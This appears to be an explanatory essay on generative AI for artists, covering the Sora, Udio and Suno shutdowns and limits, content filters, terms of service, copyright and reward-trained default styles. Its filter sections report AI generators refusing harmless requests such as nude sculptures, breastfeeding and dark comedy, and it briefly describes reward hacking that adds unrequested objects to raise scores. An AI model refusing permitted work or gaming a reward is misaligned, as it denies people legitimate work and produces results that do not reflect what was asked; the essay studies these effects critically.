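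OpenAI's main reason for closing Sora was a shortage of computing power. Generating video takes a lot of it because the model has to produce many frames that fit together, and the same processors can run other products. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that OpenAI was short of computing power and wanted to concentrate on business products, and that Sora's downloads had fallen 45% by January. Deepfakes made with the app had also caused trouble, and OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. after objections from family estates and an actors' union.

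Even a company as large as Disney could not rely on Sora. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI videos and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The deal ended when the app closed, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Disney could take its characters to another AI company, but an independent animator who had built a project around Sora had no comparable asset to offer.

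OpenAI let people use their purchased credits in Codex, its programming tool, and referred refund requests to ChatGPT's refund procedure. The credits might suit a developer, but a filmmaker who doesn't write software would find Codex a poor substitute for video generation.

Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back. But the revived Sora would probably run on a new model, and in that case the director still won't get a matching shot.

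Filmmakers could at least turn to several rivals, including Runway, Luma and Kling, though anecdotes from Reddit suggest that these services have problems too. The AI Downside's *The AI Video Squeeze* (2026), which collected complaints in August, quotes Runway users who were unhappy about the end of an unlimited plan and about a 15-second clip that used up most of someone's credits. The website exists to document the harms of AI, so the complaints it collects aren't a fair sample of video makers' experiences. No figures show how many of Sora's users moved to a rival and how many stopped making AI videos.

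### Suno: fewer downloads

Suno users had more warning. When Warner settled its lawsuit against the company in November 2025, the two announced that Suno would limit downloads and replace its models in 2026. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) gave subscribers the specific limits on 10 August 2026. From 3 September, free users could download seven songs in total, Pro subscribers 20 a month and Premier subscribers 60 a month. They could buy more, and Premier subscribers had no limit if they used Suno Studio, the company's editing program.

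Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* notes that both paid plans had previously included unlimited downloads. A Pro plan costs $8 to $10 a month and includes 2,500 credits. Ten credits produce two songs, so a subscriber can make 500 songs a month and download 20 of them, or 4%. Most of the 500 would be rejected attempts, however. Someone who finishes three songs a week needs about 13 downloads a month and may never notice the limit.

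The cap has more effect on people who work in other ways. A producer might download 30 versions of one song and cut the best bars out of each. Another subscriber might have 300 songs from before 3 September stored only in their Suno library. The cap covers those songs too, so downloading them all on the Pro plan would take 15 months. That subscriber could have saved everything during the 24 days' notice, or could pay $30 for a month of Premier and try to export the songs through Studio.

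The new terms also prohibit recording a song as it plays and require subscribers to download a song before releasing or selling it. Suno lets people keep playing and sharing their whole library on every plan, so its restriction is much milder than Udio's. Access to the library still depends on the company staying open, and Sora's closure illustrates the risk to stored work.

Suno says it limits downloads to deter fraud. Some people generate songs in bulk, upload them to streaming services and use fake plays to collect royalties. The limit makes this more expensive. On the $10 Pro plan, 500 downloads used to cost two cents each, while 20 cost 50 cents each. But a Premier subscriber can make up to 2,000 songs a month for $30, and could download them all through Studio, where downloads are unlimited, for 1.5 cents each. This exception makes sense for producers, who need many files, but fraudsters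 could use it too unless exporting from Studio is slow or Suno watches for abuse.

The limits probably have another purpose besides preventing fraud, because the Warner agreement had already included monthly caps. Music companies have a commercial interest in keeping AI songs off streaming services, where those songs compete with ordinary recordings. Suno has resisted going as far as Udio, and its chief music officer, Paul Sinclair, has argued for "open studios, not walled gardens". Universal disagrees, and according to Hu one of its executives has raised Suno's position as an issue in the continuing lawsuit. Further limits may therefore follow.

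In October 2025, *Udio × Universal* (Whittaker, 2025) warned that Suno users should pay attention to what had just happened at Udio. Anyone who started saving their songs then had ten months to do it.

### Suno: new models only

On 9 September 2026 Suno released its v6 models and retired all the earlier ones. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman (2026), described the new models in *Introducing v6* as faster, more expressive and easier to control. If they are as good as he claims, many subscribers would have moved to them voluntarily.

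Suno could have kept the old models available for the others, but its settlement with Warner required it to retire them. Warner had alleged that Suno trained them on its music without permission (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Suno has also admitted in court that it used a downloading program to obtain training audio from YouTube (Music Business Worldwide, 2026, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*). To a musician whose recording was in that data, leaving the old models online would have continued the original wrong.

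The new arrangement pays music companies, but it is less clear what musicians will receive. The partner labels receive a share of Suno's revenue from the launch and decide how much goes to their artists, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). Shulman promises separate products that will pay individual artists who choose to take part, but these were still in development when v6 came out.

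Retiring the old models did not end the legal dispute. Dellinger (2026) reports in *Suno's Latest AI Model Got Some Label Support* that Universal and Sony sued over v6 within days, arguing that Suno had trained it on songs produced by the earlier models. They say this "launders" the infringement. Suno disputes the claim on both the facts and the law. It says that v6 contains no data from Universal or Sony and that the user data consists of preferences, such as which of two versions a person chose. But a spokesperson told Gizmodo that the training data included users' "creations", which could mean songs made with the old models. If the labels win, subscribers may have to change models again.

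### A half-finished album

Suppose a musician has finished six songs for a ten-song album using Suno's v5.5 and a custom model. The seventh has good verses but a weak chorus, and the last three exist only as lyrics.

The six finished songs stay in the library unchanged, and downloading them uses six of a Pro subscriber's 20 monthly downloads. The seventh song is harder to finish because, according to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, people can continue to work on old songs, but any new version comes from v6. If the musician keeps the verses and asks for a new chorus, the two will come from different models, and the singer may sound slightly different in each. Suno offers a setting called Max Mode, which uses more credits, to keep the voice and style consistent through a song.

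For the last three songs, the musician has the lyrics and the custom model, which Suno has moved to v6 in what it calls an automatic upgrade. If Suno's custom models work like low-rank adaptation, the old correction *BA* fitted only the old weights *W*, so Suno must have trained a new correction for v6 or carried the style over another way. The musician can't compare the old and new models on a new song, because the old one no longer runs.

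The musician could release the album with a change of sound after the sixth song, which some listeners might notice and others might think was deliberate. They could use v6 to remaster or cover the six older songs, which would make the album more uniform but change recordings they were already happy with. They could also give v6 the old songs as references and ask for something similar. Suno has a tutorial on recreating the results of earlier models, so it evidently expects people to want this.

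The time a musician would need to start again would be worth more than the money spent on credits. If each song takes 25 attempts, ten songs take 250 attempts and 2,500 credits, which is one month's allowance on a Pro plan. Each attempt produces two versions, so the musician would have 500 recordings to judge. At three minutes each, listening to all of them once would take 25 hours. That time would be worth $1,000 at the $40 an hour used in the earlier illustrator example.

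Long projects are more likely than short ones to be interrupted when a company retires a model. If a company retires its models once a year, on a date that artists can't predict, a six-month project has a one-in-two chance of being interrupted, and a song that takes two weeks has about a one-in-26 chance. People who make a song in an evening face almost no risk, which may be why most of Suno's users seem untroubled.

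Suno's app reviews provide some weak evidence of this. Tools.us.org's *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives* (2026) counted the subjects of 100 App Store reviews written between 24 October and 3 November 2026, about seven weeks after the old models disappeared. Eight reviewers complained about cost and paid features and three about the latest update, while 31 mentioned enjoying the app or recommending it. But the count relied on fixed keyword rules, people who had already left were less likely to write a review, and the few musicians with an album in progress would hardly appear in a sample of this size.

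A musician who uses Suno only for demos, as Gatie does, would also lose little. The old demo can still guide the producers and singers who make the final recording, and it doesn't matter if the next demo has a different voice. The retirement matters most when the generator's output is the finished recording.

Closed ownership causes the harm, since someone with a copy of v5.5 on their own computer could have finished the album. The copyright dispute concerns the training data, so it would have been the same either way.

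### How the three cases compare

| | Udio | Sora | Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None for the end of downloads; a 48-hour window opened five days later | 33 days for the app and website; six months for the programming interface | 24 days for the download caps; 30 days for the models, with no exact date; both in outline since November 2025 |
| What users lost | All downloads after the window | The generator, and any videos not exported before deletion | Unlimited downloads outside Studio; every model before v6 |
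| What they kept | The same models; songs to play on Udio; files they had saved | Exported videos | Their whole library to play and share; limited downloads; custom models, moved to v6 |
| Company's reason | Partnership with Universal after the copyright settlement | Computing power and a narrower focus | Fraud, for the caps; a new generation of licensed models, for the retirement |
| Compensation | Extra credits, including 1,000 that don't expire | Bought credits usable in Codex; refund requests through ChatGPT | New models at the same basic credit price |

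The easiest improvement companies can make is to give users more notice. Udio's users needed only enough time to save their files. The company at first gave them none, but it later opened a 48-hour window, which shows that it could give some. OpenAI kept Sora's programming interface open five months longer than the app, probably because its business customers needed time to rebuild their products. A director with a half-finished film would also have benefited from five more months.

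More notice would not have solved everything. Under a copyright settlement, the rights holder has a say in how long the old service can run, and the AI company may have very little room to negotiate. Even a long transition only gives people time to finish what they have begun. A video maker who wants to return to the same characters in two years will still need the old model then.

The credits from Udio and OpenAI are weak compensation because people can spend them only with the company that made the change. A refund would let an unhappy subscriber pay for another tool, although even a full refund of a $10 monthly plan would do little to compensate for 25 hours of work.

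### Chatbots and stored conversations

Writers have had a similar problem with text models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. Some people who wrote fiction with the older model said on forums that its replacement had a flatter style. These posts are anecdotes too, and it is hard to tell from them whether the prose was worse or only unfamiliar. A novelist is probably better off than the musician with half an album, because the novelist can give a new model the existing chapters as a guide and rewrite any sentence that doesn't fit.

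When a company fails, it may try to sell its users' stored work. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and some users build long stories this way. The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported that month, and planned to sell users' chats along with the business. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the objections.

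In early December a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. Character.AI said the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Unlike Sora's users, an adult who had spent a year on a story could continue it on the service, but the new owner would also have the drafts and everything else the user had typed there.

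## Who decides what may be made and who owns it?

Character.AI's buyer will also be able to decide which stories people can write on the service. Every company that runs a generator sets rules on what artists can ask for, and its terms of service govern what artists can do with the results. Copyright law determines whether artists can stop others from copying those results.

### Where a company can step in

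A company can block a prompt, rewrite it without showing the user, or withhold the finished picture. It can also close the account of anyone who breaks its written policy, even if no filter caught the picture.

Artists can usually read only a company's written policy, which is a poor guide to what its model blocks. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) compared the rules of five image companies and tested 161 prompts on five models. All the companies prohibited harassment, violence, explicit nudity and "shocking" content, while only OpenAI listed health. Yet Stable Diffusion 3 blocked the most health prompts, although the rules of its maker, Stability AI, did not mention health. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's DALL-E 3 sometimes returned a black screen, a blurred picture or fewer than the usual four images. An artist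 who gets two images instead of four can't easily tell whether the cause is a content rule or a technical fault.

Rewriting a prompt instead of refusing it can change what the artist asked for. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword harmless prompts that image generators tended to refuse. Refusals fell, but human judges found that the new wording kept the original meaning in only 66% of the prompts that touched on sex and 44% of those that touched on crime. The researchers wrote their own rewriting instructions, so a company's hidden rewriting may preserve meaning better or worse.

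### Nudes, sphinxes and jokes

In Riccio and colleagues' test, the services blocked or altered the results of 24% of 805 attempts. Every prompt containing the word "nude" failed on all five models, including one for a picture of museum visitors looking at a nude sculpture. Four models refused a prompt for a breastfeeding baby and four refused one for a pole dancer, but all five accepted one for a mafia boss. The researchers chose subjects that carry social stigma and tried each prompt once per model, so the 24% figure doesn't measure how often the services refuse everyday requests.

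The problem is partly technical. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three programs that detect nudity. They struggled to tell art from pornography and showed biases related to gender and artistic style. Painters who never use AI have a similar problem when they show their work. Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver (2024), in *Exposed or Erased*, interviewed 14 visual artists whom social platforms had censored for nudity. Artists still have the pictures that a platform removes, but a generator's filter prevents them from making the pictures with that generator.

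*Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) followed 13 queer artists in the United States who used GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 in workshops. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of their 2,092 prompts, or 19%. One participant couldn't get an image of a bare-breasted sphinx in the style of the painter Gustave Moreau. Another asked GPT-4 for homoerotic poetry and said the result sounded like "the most closeted poet I've ever read". The word "female" was among those most closely linked to rejection, while "male" was linked to acceptance. Participants often repeated prompts, and most were more interested in testing or breaking the models than in finishing a piece, so other artists would probably see fewer refusals.

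Comedians had run into the same problem with earlier language models. *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues, 2024) reports on three-hour workshops with 20 professional comedians who already used AI, held at the Edinburgh Fringe in August 2023 and later online. Each comedian spent about 45 minutes writing with ChatGPT or Google's Bard, then rated how well it supported their creativity. The average rating was 54.6 out of 100, where 50 is mediocre and 90 is excellent. One comedian asked for a monologue about Asian women and got a statement about respect and inclusion, while another got a monologue from the perspective of a white man. For a third, who writes dark material, the model stopped helping, apparently because it treated the jokes as signs of suicidal intent.

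Those models are long out of date, but one participant's objection applies to any filter that acts on a first draft. Comedians often begin with material that is too offensive to perform and cut it back later. A filter removes that material before the writer has explored the idea, even though no audience would have heard the draft. The comedians also thought many of the jokes they did get were bland, so looser filters would not have fixed everything. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, part of the company that made Bard, but that doesn't seem to have softened the results.

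*Generative AI in Creative Practice* (Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, 2024) reports on 15 artists from 10 countries who used image generators. Recruitment began in October 2022, shortly after such tools became widely available. Many of the artists thought limits on the models damaged an artistic medium, and one feared the tools would become "stencils as opposed to pencils". One artist wanted the option to switch off every limit, while another wanted finer control but was happy not to see spiders or pornography.

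App reviews give a rough idea of how common such complaints are among ordinary users. *Understanding the Challenges and Opportunities of Generative AI Apps* (2025) found complaints about blocks on harmless prompts in 29% of reviews and complaints about too little blocking in 6%, apparently counting only reviews that discuss content policy. People who get what they asked for also have little reason to write about filters.

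### Whom does a refusal protect?

Many refusals protect someone other than the artist or the company. An artist in Shelby and colleagues' workshops described a person who had fine-tuned an image model on photographs of a fellow artist. The model produced realistic pictures of him doing things he had never done, and he could not control where they went. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (Shen, Bhatta and colleagues, 2025) examines 254 comments on 41 Sora videos. Some commenters found Sora's blocking inconsistent or opaque, but many also discouraged others from misusing real people's images.

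Jason Isbell and other musicians filed a class action in 2026 accusing Suno of exploiting artists' identities without consent, Axios reported. Suno said the claims had no merit. The main objection to rules against using people's likenesses is that satire needs recognisable people. A cartoonist can draw a president asleep at a summit without permission, so a ban on all pictures of politicians excludes a long tradition of political art. A ban on sexual images of real people who haven't consented restricts art much less and prevents a more serious harm.

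Rules that protect children have the clearest justification. Sexual images of children are illegal in many countries even when they are computer-generated, and some generators can produce them from photographs of real children. Artists can still reasonably object when filters block harmless pictures, such as one of a baby breastfeeding. Four of the five models refused to generate that picture, possibly because it combines a child with a partly bare body.

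Copyright rules divide artists because the same person may want both to borrow from others and to protect their own work. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 people who work in visual art and design, writing or programming. The interviewees wanted more protection than governments, companies and publishers currently provide, though their views on consent, credit and compensation were complicated. Blocking songs that imitate a named singer gives that singer some protection, but it can also stop a parody or a teaching example. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the ChatGPT version of DALL-E 3 refused 47% of prompts that mentioned copyrighted material but that the researchers judged harmless.

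Rules on illegal activity are meant to keep people from using a generator to plan or commit a crime. But novels, films and games often depict crime, and a filter that can't distinguish depicting a crime from planning one fails both the public and artists. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refused a larger share of the harmless prompts on this subject (74%) than of the harmful ones (67%).

Other refusals mainly protect the company's reputation. Two of the five models in the 2024 audit blocked a portrait of an imaginary person with severe acne, which would harm no one. The queer artists also had trouble making pictures critical of the police. Midjourney asks its customers to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content", a category that includes much of Goya's work.

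Image companies have good reasons for a cautious default setting, since Midjourney and OpenAI accept users from the age of 13 and many adults don't want to see gore by accident. But these reasons don't justify denying adults a choice. Google lets people turn off SafeSearch, the filter on its search results. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* recommends that generators let people opt in to reduced moderation in the same way, while supporting measures against intimate images made without consent. The comparison with search is imperfect because Google finds pictures that others have made, while an image company makes new ones.

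### The price of a stricter filter

Cheng and colleagues measured what artists lose when a filter blocks more harmful prompts. They wrote harmless prompts that looked risky, then rewrote them to be harmful. The table shows the share of each kind that five systems refused.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 54.6% |
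| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% |
| DALL-E 3, programming interface | 18.5% | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, open-weight | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Suppose artists and others send 1,000 risky-looking requests, of which 100 are harmful. At these rates, DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT refuses 76 of the harmful requests and 465 of the harmless ones. Through the programming interface, it refuses 57 and about 167. The ChatGPT version therefore blocks 19 more harmful pictures and about 300 more harmless ones, or roughly 16 harmless pictures for each harmful one. That is a small loss if the harmful picture is a sexual image of a child, but hard to justify if the picture is merely in bad taste.

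These systems date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers selected prompts that another model tended to refuse, so ordinary requests would be refused much less often. They suspect that OpenAI used the same kind of filter in both versions of DALL-E 3 but set it more strictly for the general public. If so, an artist's freedom depended partly on which version they used. The open-weight model refused almost nothing, which helps both painters of nudes and people who make pictures of a colleague without consent.

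Writers might welcome some refusals if they could choose them. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) asked 22 creative writers for their reactions to an AI that declined harmless requests to make them think about when to rely on it. When refusing, the AI explained what AI does badly, gave an opinion that the request was inappropriate, or suggested a way to do the work without AI. A novelist could switch such a feature on for first drafts and off for proofreading, which isn't possible with a company's content filter.

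### What the terms give and take back

Once a generator accepts a request, its terms of service matter more than its filter. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) took effect on 27 May, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January for individuals outside Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. ConductAtlas' *suno terms of service* summarizes Suno's terms.

| | Midjourney | OpenAI | Suno, according to ConductAtlas |
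|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the output | The customer, as far as the law allows | The user, as far as the law allows | The subscriber, for qualifying songs on a paid plan |
| Does the plan matter? | Companies with revenue above $1 million a year need Pro or Mega to own their output | No | Yes; free users can't earn money from songs and must credit Suno |
| What the company may do with the work | Copy, adapt, show, distribute and sublicense it, permanently | Use it to provide and improve its services | Use and modify it, permanently |
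| Training on users' work | Not mentioned in the terms | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes |
| How terms change | Continued use counts as acceptance | 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users | Not covered in the summary |
| Disputes | Arbitration in Santa Clara County, California | Individual arbitration or small claims court; 30 days to opt out of arbitration | Individual arbitration; 30 days to opt out |

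Descriptions of Suno's ownership rules conflict. Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership* quotes a revised policy under which even people with commercial rights "generally are not considered the owner". ConductAtlas reports that Suno transfers ownership to paying subscribers. The two may describe different documents or different dates. Either way, paying subscribers can sell the songs, and Music In Africa reports that Suno takes no share of the income.

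Midjourney's customers keep what they own after they cancel, but the company also keeps a permanent licence to their prompts, uploaded pictures and output. An illustrator who uploads a pencil sketch as a starting point therefore licenses the sketch too. By default, other customers can see and remix the results, and only the more expensive plans include a mode that keeps them private. The terms don't mention training, but the licence to copy and adapt is broad enough that a customer would probably struggle to object if the company trained on their work.

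Ownership also comes with conditions that make it harder to leave a provider. OpenAI forbids using output to develop competing models, and ConductAtlas notes that Suno prohibits training other AI systems on its songs. Suppose a composer has made 50 pieces on Suno and wants to fine-tune an open-weight music model on them, so that future changes at Suno won't affect their sound. This could break the contract even if the composer owns all 50 pieces. OpenAI also forbids presenting output as the work of a human, so a poet who owns a generated poem still can't claim to have written it.

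Midjourney warns in its terms that the art style may change, and asks users not to "create any dependencies on any attributes of the Services". This is sensible advice, but a graphic novelist who needs the same look for 200 pages can't follow it without using another tool.

Midjourney limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which is $120 for someone who has spent a year on a $10 monthly plan. Each side pays its own legal costs, so hiring a lawyer would usually cost the customer more than they could recover. OpenAI limits its liability to the previous 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater. Midjourney states in its guidelines that it is "not a democracy," and it can ban a customer at any time for any reason. OpenAI lets people appeal against a suspension and promises to refund prepaid, unused services if it discontinues them.

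Companies with millions of customers who each pay a few dollars a month need standard terms, and the legal risks they face from what people make are another reason to have them. Neither reason explains why those terms should include a permanent licence to an artist's sketches.

### Owning a picture that anyone can copy

OpenAI's contract gives users its rights in the output, "if any", but the company may have no copyright to give. The contract also binds only the people who agree to it. If someone else copies an illustrator's generated picture from a website, the illustrator can't enforce the contract against that person and would need a copyright to stop the copying.

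In the United States, an illustrator might not hold the copyright in a picture made with a generator. The US Copyright Office concluded in its January 2025 report on copyrightability that prompts alone, as generators then worked, don't give a person enough control to count as the result's author. Revising a prompt many times doesn't help, because the person is still choosing among pictures whose details the system determined. The Office does recognize copyright in what a person adds, which can include their own drawing or text if it remains visible in the result, creative changes made afterwards, or a creative selection and arrangement of generated parts.

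In March 2025 a federal appeals court held that American copyright requires a human author. It ruled against Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist who had named a machine as the sole author of a picture, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case. The ruling didn't settle how much a human must contribute. Jason Allen had raised that question in 2024, when he sued the Copyright Office for refusing to register a prize-winning picture he had made with more than 600 Midjourney prompts. The Office did register *A Single Piece of American Cheese* in 2025, because its maker had selected and arranged many generated pieces within one image.

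Other countries may decide differently. In 2023 a Beijing court recognised copyright in a picture made with Stable Diffusion, on the grounds that the user's prompts and settings reflected personal choices.

A songwriter might write lyrics and have Suno generate the melody, singing and instruments. If a company uses the song in an advertisement without asking, the songwriter can object to the copying of the lyrics. If the company uses only an instrumental passage, the songwriter probably has no claim in the United States. They would have a stronger case if they had composed and uploaded the melody, or had substantially rearranged the recording in other software.

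*They Didn’t Own the Music Used to Create the Platform* calls Suno's assignment of ownership to subscribers "legally meaningless in practice". It comes from PCAM, a British society for people who compose and produce music for media such as advertising, whose members compete with Suno. The phrase is too strong, because the assignment makes it hard for Suno to demand the song back or a share of the income. But the assignment can't give the subscriber a right to stop others from copying the song if the law never created one.

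Even a valid copyright might not keep a generated song unique. Suno warns in its terms, as quoted by Neon Music, that the service "may generate the same or similar output for a third party". OpenAI includes a similar warning. Copyright forbids copying, so someone who independently gets a similar song from the same model has not infringed.

Some users treat their prompts as property. Shen and colleagues found Sora users advising each other to protect their prompts and calling it theft when someone remixed a video, although the app encouraged remixing. A long, original prompt may qualify for copyright as a piece of writing, but the idea it describes doesn't, so anyone may ask for a video of the same scene in their own words.

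Copyright matters most to artists who sell exclusive rights. An illustrator can promise a publisher not to sell a generated cover to anyone else, but if the picture has no copyright, neither of them can stop a rival from putting it on another book. The illustrator could lower the price, or paint over the picture until enough of it is their own to copyright. Retouching a hand or correcting a colour probably wouldn't be enough, and even after extensive painting, copyright would cover only the parts the illustrator had changed.

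## How do built-in preferences steer how the work looks?

Any part of a generated picture that an illustrator doesn't repaint keeps the model's lighting, colours and composition, which partly reflect other people's taste. A generator that only imitated pictures from the web would produce many blurry snapshots and dull product photographs, so developers train it towards pictures that people tend to like. This gives it a default style, which appears when the user doesn't ask for a particular look and sometimes even when they ask for a different one.

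### Four steps from ratings to a default style

Developers start by choosing training pictures. A collection from the web can contain billions, too many for people to review, so a small model predicts how much people would like each one, for example on a scale from 1 to 10. The developers drop pictures that score below a threshold, so the generator learns little about the kinds of picture that seldom pass.

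Next, people compare generated pictures. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes 1.17 million such comparisons. Annotators saw two pictures for the same prompt and picked the one they preferred. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair. To qualify, each had to match reference answers from 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. The instructions asked them to weigh detail, artistry and aesthetics, not only how well a picture matched the prompt. Annotators averaged about six seconds in one published example and ten in another. Such quick judgments probably favor pictures that make a strong first impression.

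Companies can collect the same kind of data from their customers, as Suno does. Midjourney users choose among four pictures for each prompt, and Ma and colleagues turned some of those choices into 150,000 training pairs.

The third step is to fit a reward model, which gives each picture a score, *r*, for a given prompt. A standard formula turns the scores of two pictures, A and B, into the probability that a person would choose A:

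P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two pictures have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring picture's chance to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 points to every picture's score would not change the predictions.

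Finally, developers train the generator to produce pictures with higher scores. A common objective is to maximize

average of r(x, c) − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

Here *x* is a picture and *c* is the prompt. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's range of pictures has moved from the original model's, and β sets how heavily training penalises that movement. Without such a limit, the generator could drift towards strange pictures that happen to score well. Not every method uses this exact penalty, and developers can also limit the drift by stopping training early.

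The choice of β can affect how often an artist gets what they asked for. If training solves this objective exactly, the new model's chance of producing a picture is proportional to the original chance multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the picture's score. Suppose an artist asks for a dim, cluttered kitchen. The original model produces one 80 times in 100, and the other 20 times it produces a bright, tidy kitchen that scores three points higher. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of the bright kitchen by about 20, so the artist gets it 83 times in 100. With β at 3, the artist gets the bright kitchen 40 times in 100.

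Reward training can add unwanted details to a picture as well as tidy it. When Ma and colleagues trained an early version of Stable Diffusion using scores from an older reward model, HPSv2, the generator tended to add decorative lights, meaningless accessories and unrequested objects. This is called reward hacking because the additions raise the score without improving the picture. The researchers saw less reward hacking with their own reward model, HPSv3, although they judged this by looking at sample pictures.

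Some methods skip the reward model and train the generator directly on people's choices, according to an overview in *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025). Others use rewards to rewrite prompts. A service could also leave the generator unchanged, produce several pictures for each request and show only the one with the highest score. In all these cases, the user would see a consistent style but could not easily tell where it came from.

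### The art that one filter leaves out

Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected by a filter called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher who founded the nonprofit LAION, built the predictor, and many researchers have used it since. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines which pictures pass the filter.

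One analysis examined LAION's collection of about 1.2 billion pictures that had English captions and scored at least 4.5 for aesthetic quality. Only about 625,000 of them, or one in 1,900, scored at least 6.5, a threshold that researchers often use for high quality. Pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than chance to be in this top group, while those whose captions mentioned men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. The word "woman" or "women" appeared in 15,706 of the top captions, "transgender" in nine and "non-binary" in none. The analysis misses people whom the captions don't mention.

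Taylor and colleagues then ran the predictor on about 330,000 artworks, 249,351 from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York and 81,444 from the online encyclopedia WikiArt. The WikiArt results tilt strongly towards realistic views of streets, people and scenery.

| WikiArt group | Works | Works scoring at least 6.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 | 11.7% |
| Portraits | 14,112 | 693 | 4.9% |
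| Landscapes | 13,358 | 505 | 3.8% |
| Nudes | 1,923 | 3 | 0.2% |
| Abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 | 0% |
| Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 97.2% |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 0% |

Cortès painted Paris streets, and nearly all of his works in the collection fall in the top group. A generator trained only on that group would learn from hundreds of pictures like his and almost none like Picasso's.

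Only 177 of the Metropolitan Museum's images reached the 6.5 threshold. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177. None came from the museum's departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas.

Taylor and colleagues argue that the predictor scores art according to white, western tastes. They note that the gap between cultures in the museum data may also have a second explanation, because the predictor gives low scores to photographs of three-dimensional objects and some departments consist mostly of objects. European sculpture and decorative arts had a median score of 4.72, and only one of its 37,709 images reached 6.5. The median for African, Oceanian and ancient American art was almost the same, at 4.71. Comparing paintings with paintings and carvings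 with carvings would show how much of the gap between cultures remains.

The predictor's training data help explain its scores. About 60% of the pictures came from an English-language photography contest website and dated from 2002 to 2012. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings. Eighteen enthusiasts rated the last 6%, which came from a collection meant to teach the predictor about text in pictures. Schuhmann said in a video that he weighted the three sets according to his own taste.

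Schuhmann also averaged the ratings, which hides disagreement. If half the voters give a photograph 9 and half give it 1, it gets the same 5 as a photograph that everyone finds ordinary. The paper that introduced the contest data had reported that photographs with divided votes tended to be unconventional.

Schuhmann invited others to improve the predictor, and some have tried. Ma and colleagues found it strongly biased toward oil paintings, so they trained a replacement on 20,000 newly rated pictures. They also selected the best pictures within each category, so that product photographs weren't ranked against mountain sunsets. This makes the subjects more varied, but the new raters' taste still determines which pictures count as best.

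The audit shows what the filter removes, but not how much this changes a generator's pictures. Measuring that would require training two otherwise identical generators, one on filtered pictures and one on unfiltered pictures. It is also unclear how many current models depend on LAION's predictor, because developers now disclose less about their training data. In 2024, Stability AI described the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "filtered publicly available data" and synthetic data.

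### Asking ten generators for ugly pictures

A default style matters less if artists can get a different one by asking. *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they can. It is a position paper, which argues for a view, and the machine-learning conference ICML accepted it in 2026.

The researchers took 300 captions of everyday photographs and, for each one, randomly chose two to four of 12 aesthetic dimensions, such as lighting, colour, detail and emotion. A language model then rewrote the caption to request what raters would normally mark as bad on those dimensions. For example, a caption about a dog on a beach might become a request for the same dog in muddy colours and harsh light, with a gloomy mood.

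Each generator made one picture from the plain caption and one from the "ugly" prompt. A language model then judged which picture fitted the ugly prompt better, and the researchers counted a success when it chose the one made from that prompt. They also used HPSv3 to score the pictures made from the ugly prompts against the plain captions, so a high score means the picture still looked conventionally attractive.

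| Generator | Success rate | HPSv3 score of the "ugly" pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | 56.0% | 9.07 |
| DanceFlux (Flux Dev with reward training) | 36.3% | 12.78 |
| PrefFlux (Flux Dev with a different reward training) | 59.7% | 10.21 |
| Flux Krea | 78.3% | 7.71 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 71.7% | 4.44 |
| Playground | 58.0% | 7.13 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 70.7% | 6.54 |
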